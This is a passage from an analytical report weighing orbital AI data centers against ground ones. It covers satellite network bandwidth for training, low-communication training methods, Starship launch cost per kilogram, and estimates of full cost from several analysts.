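Van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites that carry one rack each. In his model of training, every rack holds a full copy of the AI model and processes its own share of a batch of text. From that text, each rack calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to every parameter. The racks then average their gradients and update all the copies before the next step begins. This averaging, known as all-reduce, sends data across the whole network.

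The measure he uses is bisection bandwidth, the data per second that can pass between two halves of the network. On the ground, each rack has 72 links of 100 gigabytes a second, and switches let any rack reach any other. Van Berkel assumes that half of this capacity is available between the two halves:

½ × 8,000 × 72 × 100 = 28.8 million gigabytes per second, or 28,800 terabytes.

Satellites can't have that many lasers. Van Berkel connects each one only to its nearest neighbors, in either a flat grid of about 89 by 90 or a cube of 20 by 20 by 20. Extra links join opposite edges of the grid, so a cut through the middle crosses two rows of links in the flat grid and two layers in the cube. With Starlink's 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second, the totals are:

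- flat grid: 2 × 89 × 12.5 ≈ 2,200 gigabytes, or about 2.2 terabytes per second
- cube: 2 × 400 × 12.5 = 10,000 gigabytes, or 10 terabytes per second.

The ground network is therefore about 2,900 to 13,000 times faster. Training wouldn't slow down by that much, because the ground network has capacity to spare. The slowdown depends on how much computing the racks do for each byte they exchange:

calculations per byte = (6 / 12) × tokens per batch

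Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and van Berkel assumes that the racks exchange 12 bytes per parameter at each step. With a batch of one million tokens, the racks do 500,000 calculations for every byte they exchange. The cube's 10 terabytes a second can then support 5 exaflops of computing, and the flat grid can support about 1.1. The racks on the ground sustain about 2,000 exaflops, so training on the satellites would be about 400 times slower in a cube and 1,800 times slower in a flat grid. Van Berkel describes the result as a cost increase of 100 times or more and stresses that it is only a rough indication.

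### Larger batches and faster links

A batch of one million tokens is far too small for a gigawatt of compute. Split across 8,000 racks, it comes to 125 tokens per rack, or fewer than two per GPU. Each training step of a trillion-parameter model would take only three milliseconds, after which the GPUs would have to average their gradients again.

Published batch sizes are larger. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on batches of up to 16 million tokens, and DeepSeek used about 63 million for its V3 model. Both models date from 2024, and the leading US companies don't publish their batch sizes. In van Berkel's formula, a batch with 16 times as many tokens needs one-sixteenth as much communication for the same amount of computing.

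DeepSeek's model gains less from its large batches than this suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The amount of computing depends on the 37 billion, but the racks still have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion. The large batches therefore improve the ratio by only about 3.5 times.

Suncatcher's planned links would help more, because 10 terabits a second is 100 times van Berkel's figure. Putting both changes into his formula gives these slowdowns compared with the ground:

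| Batch | Flat grid, 100 Gb/s | Cube, 100 Gb/s | Flat grid, 10 Tb/s | Cube, 10 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens, van Berkel's case | 1,800 times | 400 times | 18 times | 4 times |
| 16 million, as for Llama 3.1 | 110 times | 25 times | 1.1 times | None |
| 63 million, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 510 times | 115 times | 5 times | 1.2 times |

The formula leaves out two effects that roughly cancel. The usual ways of averaging gradients on a grid send the data across the middle of the grid two or three times, which makes the slowdown worse. But 12 bytes per parameter is a high estimate, since 16-bit gradients need only about four bytes per round trip.

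With today's links, van Berkel's conclusion holds even with larger batches, because training would still be at least 25 times slower. With 10-terabit links, the network might hardly slow training, but the satellites would be very hard to operate because thousands of them would have to fly in formation and keep 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams on target. In a cube, some satellites would also shade others from the Sun. Larger satellites wouldn't necessarily help. Van Berkel points out that if each had eight times the computing power, the cube would shrink to 10 by 10 by 10, and only a quarter as many links would cross the middle.

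Van Berkel thinks that cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within two or three years and that even ten years looks optimistic. The shorter forecast is safe, since Google won't test its first link in orbit until 2027. The ten-year forecast is much less certain because link speeds and training methods are both improving.

### Training with less communication

Van Berkel sees "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce", but researchers have found ways to use it much less often. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then average the changes to their parameters and continue training from the result.

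Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe Google's latest version of DiLoCo in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. It splits the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step while the chips keep working, so each piece is exchanged once every 24 steps. In their tests, this needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. A five-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for one trained the ordinary way.

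Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. Many satellite links are already faster than these connections.

The method also helps with hardware failures, which could waste about a third of an ordinary training run's time in orbit. When a chip fails, only its group has to stop. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could continue with fewer chips.

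Compressing the changes saves more capacity. Douillard and colleagues at Google cut each value from 16 bits to 4 with almost no loss of quality, but at 2 bits the model's error rose by 32%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, found that one bit per value was enough for a small language model early in training. Google's test used a much larger model and trained it for longer, so four bits is the safer assumption. Reddy also found that training could miss about 2% of its exchanges with little effect, so a laser link could be interrupted briefly. However, one run failed completely when errors corrupted the few bits that set the scale for a whole block of values, so satellites would have to check those bits and discard damaged data.

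Suppose 8,000 satellites formed 16 groups of 500 to train a trillion-parameter model. If a step took five seconds, each group would have to send four trillion bits every two minutes, or about 33 gigabits a second. A single Starlink laser could carry that, even between groups thousands of kilometers apart.

Communication within each group is harder, because the 500 satellites would still average their gradients at every step. Van Berkel's formula shows that a flat grid with 10-terabit links would be nearly as fast as a data center on the ground if each group processed four million tokens per step. With today's links, it would be about 100 times slower. Low-communication training therefore reduces the formation needed from 8,000 satellites to about 500, which is still six times the size of Google's example.

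Using thousands of smaller groups, with one satellite in each, would remove the need for formations, but nobody has shown that this works. Google tested 2 to 16 groups, and model quality fell slightly at 16. It compared quality only for models of up to nine billion parameters. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that when groups exchange data less often, their copies of the model drift further apart and the average becomes a worse guide to the next step. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all groups synchronize exactly, which would suit a large network with unreliable links. These methods are promising, but nobody has yet tested them on close to a gigawatt of compute.

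### How much AI work could move to orbit

AI companies use their chips for more than answering users. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference for users. Most of the rest went to research experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Some experiments need thousands of chips, but others would fit on a single satellite.

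Part of reinforcement learning also suits satellites. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts, called sampling, is a form of inference. Each satellite could work on different problems and send back only text and scores.

Sampling can take up more than half of the chips' time. Generating a token takes about two calculations per parameter, while training on it takes six. But chips are less efficient when sampling because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reach 10% of their peak speed when sampling and 40% when training, sampling takes 57% of the time. The share is higher if the company discards many of the attempts instead of training on them.

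The satellites would need regular copies of the updated model. Sending a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, or about five minutes at 25. Satellites could pass the copy to one another, and those still waiting for it could keep working with a slightly older version. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in a similar way, using computers in many places to generate samples and send them over the internet. Problems that require the model to run software would be harder to move to orbit, because the satellite would need enough ordinary processors to run the software on board or would have to wait for a computer on the ground to run it.

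Small experiments, sampling and inference for users could plausibly make up more than half of a leading company's computing, though no company publishes a current breakdown. That would be enough work to use the first several gigawatts of orbital compute without any training across satellites. The largest training runs would stay on the ground, where moving inference to orbit could free power for them. A company would benefit fully only if the freed power were at a site large enough for those runs, and many inference data centers are too small or too far apart.

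## What it costs to launch a kilogram

At 18 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt of compute weighs 18,000 to 40,000 tons. Each $100 increase in the price per kilogram to low Earth orbit adds $1.8 billion to $4 billion to the launch cost. At $1,500 per kilogram, the lowest figure in common use for today's rockets, the launches alone would cost $27 billion to $60 billion.

### Why today's figure ranges from $1,500 to $3,600

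Launch cost is what the rocket's operator spends on a flight, and launch price is what a customer pays. SpaceX pays the launch cost when it launches its own satellites, while Google and Starcloud pay the launch price.

The price of a launch can be far higher than what it costs the launch company. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 flight at $74 million, according to the analysis site Live in the Future. A typical flight from Florida carries 29 Starlink satellites of about 575 kilograms each, or 16.7 tons, and a customer with the same load would pay about $4,400 per kilogram. SpaceX doesn't publish its own cost, but one of its managers said in 2020 that a flight with a used booster cost $28 million, which is about $1,700 per kilogram for the same load.

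The published figures also mix different rockets and payloads:

- $3,600 is the price that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use for a Falcon 9 that recovers its booster.
- $2,700 is a NASA figure for Falcon 9 that SpaceX repeats in its prospectus, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. The trade site New Space Economy traces it to a $62 million price divided by 22,800 kilograms. The price is out of date, and Falcon 9 can lift that much only if SpaceX throws the booster away.
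- $1,500 is Forethought's figure for launch cost today. It matches the prospectus's claim for the larger Falcon Heavy, 92% below a historical average of $18,500, so it is probably a price and not a cost.

The Falcon Heavy figure probably has the same flaw as the $2,700 one. The rocket reaches its full capacity of about 64 tons only if SpaceX discards all three boosters. Musk priced such a flight at $150 million in 2018, or about $2,350 per kilogram. A company buying launches today should expect to pay well over $2,000 per kilogram.

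Lower launch costs don't automatically mean lower prices for customers. Falcon 9's list price rose from $62 million to $74 million even as SpaceX learned to reuse a single booster more than 30 times. The increase was smaller than inflation, but SpaceX kept most of the savings from reuse. New Space Economy points out that Musk's per-kilogram figures for Starship are SpaceX's own costs, not prices he has offered to anyone.

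SpaceX's accounts don't show the cost of a flight either. Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reports that the launch business brought in about $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money. Live in the Future explains that dividing that revenue by all 170 launches, which gives $24 million each, is meaningless because 122 of those flights carried Starlinks, for which SpaceX records no launch revenue.

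The loss probably comes from Starship, since SpaceX spent about $3 billion developing it that year, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Forecasts of Starship's cost per flight usually leave this spending out. Recovering five years of spending at that rate, or $15 billion, would add $100 per kilogram over 1,000 flights carrying 150 tons each, but only $10 per kilogram over 10,000 flights.

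### Google's learning curve

One way to forecast launch prices is to extend the past trend. In many industries, the price of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues find that SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% for each doubling of the total mass it has launched. As a formula,

price = starting price × (total mass ÷ starting mass)^(−0.32)

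One projection starts from the introduction of Falcon Heavy in 2018, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tons and its lowest price was $1,800 per kilogram. Cutting that price ninefold, to $200, would take almost ten doublings of the total mass launched, or about 370,000 tons. Starship could launch that much in about 1,800 flights of 200 tons each. At 180 flights a year, this would take ten years, and the price would reach $200 around 2035. Reaching $300 would require launching about 70% less mass.

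The number of flights needed depends heavily on the learning rate. Google's team found rates between 18% and 24%, which varied with the price data and the starting rocket. At 24%, about 500 flights would be enough, while at 18% it would take 4,300.

The projection depends even more on its starting point. SpaceX has launched roughly 7,000 tons, judging from its number of flights. On Google's curve, the price should already have fallen to about $720 per kilogram, but the lowest list prices are still at least twice that. If the curve restarted from 7,000 tons and $1,800, the price would reach $200 after about 32,000 more Starship flights.

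Google's team acknowledges this sensitivity. They chose the debut of Falcon Heavy because they think a new rocket's price reflects its real economics, and they describe the result as what those economics could support, not as a prediction. But SpaceX's prices have fallen in steps as it introduced new rockets, so a curve fitted to three rockets is weak evidence for the price of a fourth.

A University of Cambridge study of every orbital launch since 1960 found a similar rate, 21.2% per doubling, according to Space Daily's *Rocket launch costs are falling faster than steamship freight did* (2026). The study forecasts a price of about $300 per kilogram by 2040, a fall of 90% (Young, *$300 a kilo*, 2026). That price is higher than Google's and would come five years later. For the learning curve alone to produce that fall, the world would have to launch about 800 times as much mass as it has so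 far.

Nobody would launch that much without a large new customer. Google's team names space computing as one possibility, which makes the argument partly circular, because orbital data centers need cheap launches, which in turn depend on demand from something like orbital data centers.

### Building the cost from the rocket's parts

The other method adds up what a flight costs. Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called Ship. Forethought assumes that the booster costs $60 million to build and the ship $30 million. The cost per kilogram is then

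(booster ÷ its flights + ship ÷ its flights + operations) ÷ payload

where operations covers fuel, ground crews and refurbishment between flights.

| Case | Flights per booster / ship | Building cost per flight | Operations | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expendable | 1 / 1 | $90M | $5M | 200 tons | $475 |
| Booster reuse only | 10 / 1 | $36M | $5M | 180 tons | $228 |
| Early full reuse | 10 / 10 | $9M | $5M | 150 tons | $93 |
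| Full reuse at Falcon's level | 25 / 25 | $3.6M | $4M | 150 tons | $51 |
| Very high reuse | 100 / 100 | $0.9M | $2M | 150 tons | $19 |

The payload falls as reuse increases because a stage that lands must carry landing fuel and equipment. Even so, recovering the ship more than halves the cost. In the second row, the discarded ship accounts for $30 million of the $41 million cost of each flight.

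After about ten flights, further reuse helps much less, and other assumptions matter more. Changing one assumption at a time in the $93 case gives:

| Change | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Both stages fly 25 times, operations still $5M | $57 |
| Both stages cost twice as much to build | $153 |
| Refurbishment takes 15% of the building cost each time | $163 |
| Payload of 100 tons | $140 |
| Payload of 50 tons | $280 |

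Forethought's $5 million for operations leaves about $3 million for refurbishment, or 3% of what the rocket cost to build. If the true share were 15%, even 100 flights per vehicle wouldn't bring the cost below $100 per kilogram. Reusing a vehicle doesn't guarantee a low cost. NASA's Space Shuttle orbiters returned from space 133 times, but launching a kilogram still cost around $55,000. Brown (2026) cautions in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* that the Shuttle, Falcon and Starship figures measure different things, but the Shuttle was expensive under any accounting method.

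Payload matters just as much, since a flight costs nearly the same whether it is full or half empty. *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026) gives Starship's design payload as more than 100 tons, while Forethought assumes 150 tons for the reusable version. An orbital data center also needs a dawn-dusk orbit, which a rocket reaches by flying roughly north or south, with no help from Earth's eastward spin. A rough calculation suggests that this would cut Starship's payload by about a third, which alone would raise the cost per kilogram from $93 to about $140. The satellites must also be compact enough to reach the weight limit before they fill the cargo bay.

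Accidents also limit reuse. If SpaceX lost a vehicle on 5% of flights, vehicles designed for 25 flights would average only 14, and Forethought's estimate would rise from $51 to $68 per kilogram.

Google's team made a similar calculation for Starship V4, a planned version of the rocket. *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* (Gene, 2026) describes V4 as 40% longer, with nine engines. The team estimates about $460 per kilogram without reuse, $60 with ten uses of each part and $15 with a hundred. These figures are lower than Forethought's mainly because the team assumes a 200-ton payload and refurbishment at 1% of the vehicle's cost, as on Falcon 9.

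They also tested refurbishment at 15% and got $38 per kilogram with a hundred uses. The arithmetic that reproduces their other results gives about $80 in that case, so they probably applied the 15% to only part of the vehicle. Fuel alone costs about $8 per kilogram, so launch can't cost less than that. Forethought estimates a minimum of $13, which includes ground operations.

### From dollars per kilogram to dollars per kilowatt

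Google chose $200 as its target because launching a power supply would then cost about as much as buying electricity on the ground. Its example is a Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kilograms, produces an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts five years:

575 kg × $200 ÷ 28 kW ÷ 5 years ≈ $820 per kilowatt per year.

The paper gives $810 because it doesn't round the power first. At $3,600 per kilogram, the same satellite costs $14,700 per kilowatt-year to launch.

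To estimate the cost of powering a data center on the ground, the paper takes US electricity prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 9% to 40% for cooling and other overhead. That comes to $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. Large data centers usually pay prices near the bottom of that range. At 8 cents and 10% overhead, a kilowatt costs about $770 a year, which launches at $200 per kilogram would roughly match.

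The result is sensitive to the satellite's weight and power. If the v2 mini really generates only about 20 kilowatts, as Starlink V3's panels suggest, the launch cost rises to more than $1,100. For an orbital data center, the range of 18 to 40 kilograms per kilowatt gives:

| Launch price per kilogram | 18 kg per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | $13,000 a year | $28,800 a year |
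| $1,500 | $5,400 | $12,000 |
| $200 | $720 | $1,600 |
| $100 | $360 | $800 |
| $50 | $180 | $400 |

With satellites similar to today's, the launch price has to fall to about $100 per kilogram, not $200, to match an ordinary electricity bill.

Google's comparison also omits the cost of the satellite. The team left out chips because a data center needs them on Earth or in orbit, and left out infrastructure and buildings because it treats them as separate from power. That is reasonable for chips and buildings, but solar panels are the satellite's power plant, and a utility's price per kilowatt-hour already includes its power plants. Forethought's estimates for panels come to $150 to $240 per kilowatt-year. Radiators, frame, thrusters and laser links would add more.

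A company pays for a launch up front but pays for electricity as it uses it. Spreading the launch payment over five years at 10% interest raises the cost from $810 to about $1,070.

### Where Starship stands

SpaceX has now caught one upper stage but has never reflown one. Flight 15 lifted off from Texas on November 13, 2026, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. The upper stage circled Earth 14 times, and the next day the launch tower caught it between two mechanical arms (Smith 2026, *SpaceX Catches a Starship*). SpaceX had tried to put Starship into orbit only once before, on Flight 14 on September 28, which also deployed 26 satellites.

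SpaceX lost Flight 15's booster, which was supposed to return to the tower but diverted to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). The company has caught three boosters, on Flights 5, 7 and 8, and has flown used boosters twice, but all of those boosters were older models.

The current Starship model, Version 3, first flew in May 2026, and SpaceX has not yet recovered a Version 3 booster. Several of the first booster's engines failed to run properly during its attempted return, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). In July, the next booster reached its target off Texas but hit the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026).

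Soon after the catch, Musk said that the recovered ship could probably fly again after a few weeks of refurbishment, though immediate reuse would need design changes (TecStudio, *Elon Musk diz que Starship Ship 42 pode voar de novo*, 2026). Within the week he had decided to retire it and put it on display (Wall, *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*, 2026). Engineers can still learn a lot by inspecting it, but the first evidence of what refurbishment costs will have to come from a later ship.

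Starship had not flown again as of December 7. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that SpaceX plans to launch Flight 16, with a new upper stage, on December 16 at the earliest. A launch that day would come 33 days after the previous one, the shortest gap yet between Starship flights.

For now, Starship is no cheaper per kilogram than Falcon 9. SpaceX will not refly either stage of Flight 15, so the flight was effectively expendable. Its satellites weighed roughly two tons each, or about 50 tons in total. At Forethought's figure of $95 million for an expendable flight, the launch cost works out to about $1,900 per kilogram, slightly more than SpaceX's own cost on Falcon 9.

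### Signs that $200 or $100 is near

SpaceX's prospectus says that Starship could cut launch costs by as much as 99% from the historical average. That would bring the cost to about $185 per kilogram. In November Musk told the investor Ron Baron that he expected less than $100, according to Life.ru's *Маск назвал стоимость доставки груза на орбиту в будущем* (2026). The prospectus is the better guide because a company can be sued for misleading statements in it.

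Since SpaceX is unlikely to publish its costs, outsiders have to watch the flights:

- **A ship flies again.** If boosters last ten flights and the payload is 150 tons, a ship that flies just twice brings the cost to about $173. At 100 tons, it needs four flights to get below $200.
- **Payloads pass 100 tons.** Flights with 50 tons would miss $200 even with ten uses of both stages.
- **SpaceX regularly recovers both stages.** One spectacular catch doesn't lower the average cost if the next few vehicles end up in the sea.
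- **The same ship flies again within days or weeks.** A short turnaround is the best outside evidence of cheap refurbishment, because months of work on a heat shield cost a lot of money.
- **Individual ships reach 10 to 20 flights.** Ten flights of both stages give about $93 at 150 tons, while at 100 tons it takes about 18 flights to reach $100.

Falcon 9 offers a rough guide to how long it could take a Starship upper stage to reach its tenth flight. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, first reflew one in March 2017, and flew one for the tenth time in May 2021, almost five and a half years after the first landing. At that pace, a Starship upper stage would make its tenth flight in 2032, or in mid-2029 if SpaceX moved twice as fast.

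SpaceX has far more experience now, and it reflew a Super Heavy booster only seven months after first catching one. But an upper stage re-enters the atmosphere much faster than a booster, and its heat shield has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C each time. SpaceX's own cost could fall to about $200 per kilogram by 2028, while $100 is more likely to come between 2029 and 2032.

### Whether a rival could match Starship

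Blue Origin's New Glenn is the closest competitor but is well behind. It carries 45 tons to low Earth orbit, and Blue Origin first landed its booster in November 2025. In June 2026, the company was promising to resume flights by the end of the year, according to Spaceflight Now.

New Glenn's upper stage is expendable, and Forethought reports that Blue Origin studied a reusable one from 2021 to 2025 before shelving it. To launch 45 tons at $200 per kilogram, a flight would have to cost $9 million, including a new upper stage. A larger version, planned for perhaps 2027, would carry more than 70 tons, so a flight could cost about $14 million at the same price per kilogram. Both flight costs look out of reach unless Blue Origin recovers the upper stage.

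China's Long March 9 has a planned payload of 150 tons, comparable to Starship's, but Forethought doesn't expect it to fly until 2030 to 2033. Its first flights would probably cost far more than later ones, as Starship's do. US export rules also bar US companies such as Google and Starcloud from launching most satellites on Chinese rockets, so they couldn't count on using it.

The price of a launch depends most on SpaceX's lack of rivals. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put its margin on launches at up to 75%, so customers pay as much as four times the cost. They expect competition to reduce that margin. Until then, a cost of $93 per kilogram could mean a price of about $370, and SpaceX would have to cut its cost to $50 before outside customers paid $200. Because SpaceX pays only the cost of its own launches, it could find orbital computing worthwhile years before Google or Starcloud did, even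 with identical satellites.

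## The full cost of a gigawatt in orbit and on the ground

Launch is only part of the cost of an orbital data center. The operator must also buy chips and satellites, including their solar panels, radiators, frames, engines and laser links, and launch extra satellites to make up for failures. A ground operator buys the same chips but pays for buildings, land, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes instead of satellites and launches.

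Nishball and colleagues priced both bills for a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, which draws 30.5 kilowatts, using 2026 technology. They express the result as the cost of running one GPU for an hour:

| Cost per GPU-hour | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building and cooling, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Running costs | $0.21 | $0.36 |
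| Total (rounded) | $2.37 | $8.64 |

The hardware in the first row costs almost the same in both places. The 19-cent gap comes from the cost of capital, because Nishball and colleagues assume investors would want a return of 15% a year from an unproven orbital business and 10.3% from an ordinary data center.

The second row accounts for the difference in cost. The ground facility costs $382,000 and lasts 15 years, while the satellite costs $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch, and lasts five years. Even if launch were free, the orbital cluster would cost about $5.40 per GPU-hour, more than twice as much as the ground cluster.

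After adding spare GPUs and downtime from radiation, Nishball and colleagues arrive at $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground.

### Why free sunlight saves so little

Electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. In the ground cluster, each GPU accounts for about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the servers. Nishball and colleagues assume that the cluster runs at 80% of full power, that cooling and other overheads add 35%, and that electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is then

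1.9 × 0.80 × 1.35 × $0.087 ≈ $0.18 an hour,

which is less than 8% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computing on the ground by the same 8%. For the ground cluster to cost as much as the orbital one, electricity would have to cost more than $3 per kilowatt-hour, about 35 times the assumed price.

Van Berkel's estimates for a full gigawatt are similar. The site costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, including chips, and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Over five years, energy makes up 5% to 8% of the total cost.

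An orbital operator still pays for power, because it has to buy solar panels up front. Even if its satellites and launches were free, it could save at most what a ground operator spends on everything except chips. In the model from Nishball and colleagues, that is 57 cents of $2.37, or 24%.

### Forethought's estimate for a gigawatt

Forethought compares three ground sites with three orbital systems over five years. Every case includes $25.6 billion of IT hardware, mostly chips. The last column subtracts it to show what the operator pays for everything else:

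| Case | Five-year total | Without IT hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar and batteries with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, own solar and batteries only | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, $100 per kilogram, hardware 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
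| Orbit, $50 per kilogram, hardware 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Cheaper launches produce only part of the saving in the two cheaper orbital cases, which also assume lighter hardware. Orbit's apparent cost advantage over the ground once launches cost about $100 per kilogram therefore reflects both assumptions.

Forethought's $250 case implies about 44 kilograms per kilowatt, or 44,000 tons for a gigawatt. Each $100 cut in the launch price per kilogram saves $4.4 billion, or $6.1 billion after adding the 38% that Forethought allows for failed chips. Cutting the price from $250 to $50 without changing the satellite would lower the total to about $36.1 billion, barely less than the cheapest ground site. The remaining $5.8 billion of savings in the $50 case has to come from lighter and cheaper satellites.

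By the same arithmetic, the heavier satellite would match the cost of the solar-and-gas site at a launch price of about $62 per kilogram, the grid-powered site at $75, and the site with only solar and batteries at $156. At $100 per kilogram, the orbital system would cost about $39.1 billion, more than the solar-and-gas or grid-powered site but less than the one with only solar and batteries.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Forethought's study have questioned other inputs. One pointed to a US government laboratory's estimate of about $0.7 billion per gigawatt for cooling on the ground, compared with Forethought's $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Another doubted that $4 billion would buy the engines, steering, laser links, batteries and testing for thousands of satellites. Accepting either objection would make orbit more expensive relative to the ground. Forethought's totals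 are a reasonable middle estimate of the cost on the ground and an optimistic estimate of the cost in orbit.

### The $250 break-even for power alone

Forethought also says that solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than off-grid power on the ground at about $250 per kilogram. This figure covers only the power supply and depends on an unequal comparison.

For each kilowatt of continuous power, Starlink-type panels cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms. The ground alternative, with solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a gas turbine, costs $5,590, including five years of fuel. The break-even launch price is therefore

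($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 ≈ $250 per kilogram.

The $5,590 includes the full price of building the ground plant, although most of the plant would still work when the satellite burned up. In its full-gigawatt totals, Forethought spreads ground construction over 20 years. Spreading it the same way here, with 10% interest on both the plant and the satellite, cuts the break-even price to about $75 per kilogram. Without interest, it would be below $20. Lighter panels would raise the $75 to about $210, and replacing the batteries partway through would raise both figures a little.

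### Where the models disagree

Estimates of the cost on the ground are fairly close together. Excluding chips, five years of a gigawatt costs about $13 billion at the rates from Nishball and colleagues and $11 billion to $17 billion according to Forethought. Estimates for orbit run from under $5 billion to more than $150 billion, so nearly all the disagreement is about the cost of satellites.

Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, published a web calculator that shows which inputs matter most. *Crunching the numbers* (2026), an Economist article, used it to estimate the cost of a gigawatt over five years, excluding chips. The estimate for a ground site was $15.9 billion. The estimate for an orbital system was $51.1 billion, assuming a launch price of $500 per kilogram and satellites like today's Starlinks, which supply 37 watts per kilogram and cost an estimated $22 per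 watt to build.

The journalists then replaced the Starlink figures with Starcloud's targets of 70 watts per kilogram and less than $5 per watt. The orbital total fell to $16.7 billion, 5% more than the total on the ground. Lowering the launch price to $200 brought it to $12.1 billion, and assuming that 5% of GPUs fail each year instead of 9% brought it to $11.1 billion.

Switching satellites saved $34.4 billion, cheaper launches saved $4.6 billion and better chips saved $1 billion. Most of the satellite saving came from the lower build cost. Before spares, a gigawatt of satellites costs $22 billion at $22 per watt and $5 billion at $5 per watt. The new satellites were also lighter, which saved another $6.4 billion in launch costs.

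The main estimates start from very different satellites. Build cost here means everything except chips and launch, and some entries follow from other numbers that the sources give:

| Estimate | Build cost per watt | Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch price per kilogram | Allowance for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | $49 | about 33 | about $1,600 | 20% spare GPUs |
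| McCalip, Starlink-like satellites | $22 | 27 | $500 | 9% of GPUs a year |
| McCalip, Starcloud's satellites | $5 | 14 | $500 | 9% of GPUs a year |
| Forethought, most expensive orbital case | about $5 | 44 | $250 | 9% of GPUs a year |

The $49 is for a small early satellite built with current technology, so mass production should reduce it a lot. Starlink is the best evidence of how much. McCalip estimates that Starlink's build cost fell from $32 per watt for the first version to $22 for the current one, after SpaceX had made thousands of satellites.

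Starcloud argues that its satellites will be cheaper because they don't need Starlink's expensive antennas for reaching customers on the ground. That should help, but the target is still ambitious. At 37 watts per kilogram, a Starlink satellite costs about $810 per kilogram to build. Starcloud's figures imply $350, less than half as much, even though its satellites would also need large radiators that nobody has mass-produced.

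### Three consultants' estimates

The consulting firm BCG is more pessimistic. It puts the 20-year cost of a megawatt, including chips, at $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Chips account for about half of the orbital cost, or at least $330 million, so BCG expects an orbital operator to spend more on chips than a ground operator spends on everything.

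The likely reason is that BCG assumes a 30% failure rate today and treats many failures as the loss of a whole satellite, so the operator has to replace the chips as well as the satellite. Assuming the same chips in both places is fair only if satellites rarely fail completely.

BCG estimates that if launch prices fell by two-thirds and satellites weighed half as much, the cost in orbit would be 1.8 times the cost on the ground at a 30% failure rate, and 1.5 times at 10%. If Starship works as planned and the failure rate is 5%, the ratio falls to 1.1, but BCG finds no case in which orbit is cheaper.

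Bain & Company, another consulting firm, estimates that a data center in orbit costs only about 50% more per kilowatt today than one on the ground, and could become cheaper by the mid-2030s. Its estimate for today is too favorable to orbit because it uses a Falcon 9 cost of about $600 per kilogram, while SpaceX's own 2020 figure implies about $1,700 for a load of Starlinks. Bain estimates that a gigawatt would need about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, or 23,000 tons, which would cost about $14 billion to launch at $600 per kilogram and $39 billion at $1,700. Bain's conclusion that launch costs need to fall to $50 to $100 per kilogram is more useful because it doesn't depend on the current price.

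*Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (The Futurum Group, 2026) puts today's cost, excluding chips, at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, and attributes most of the gap to launch. Nishball and colleagues estimate about $100 and $12.50, but launch makes up only half of their orbital cost. Cheaper launches on Starship could therefore close most of the gap under Futurum's estimate, but under Nishball and colleagues' estimate, satellites would also need to become much cheaper.

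### Starcloud's table for a 40-megawatt cluster

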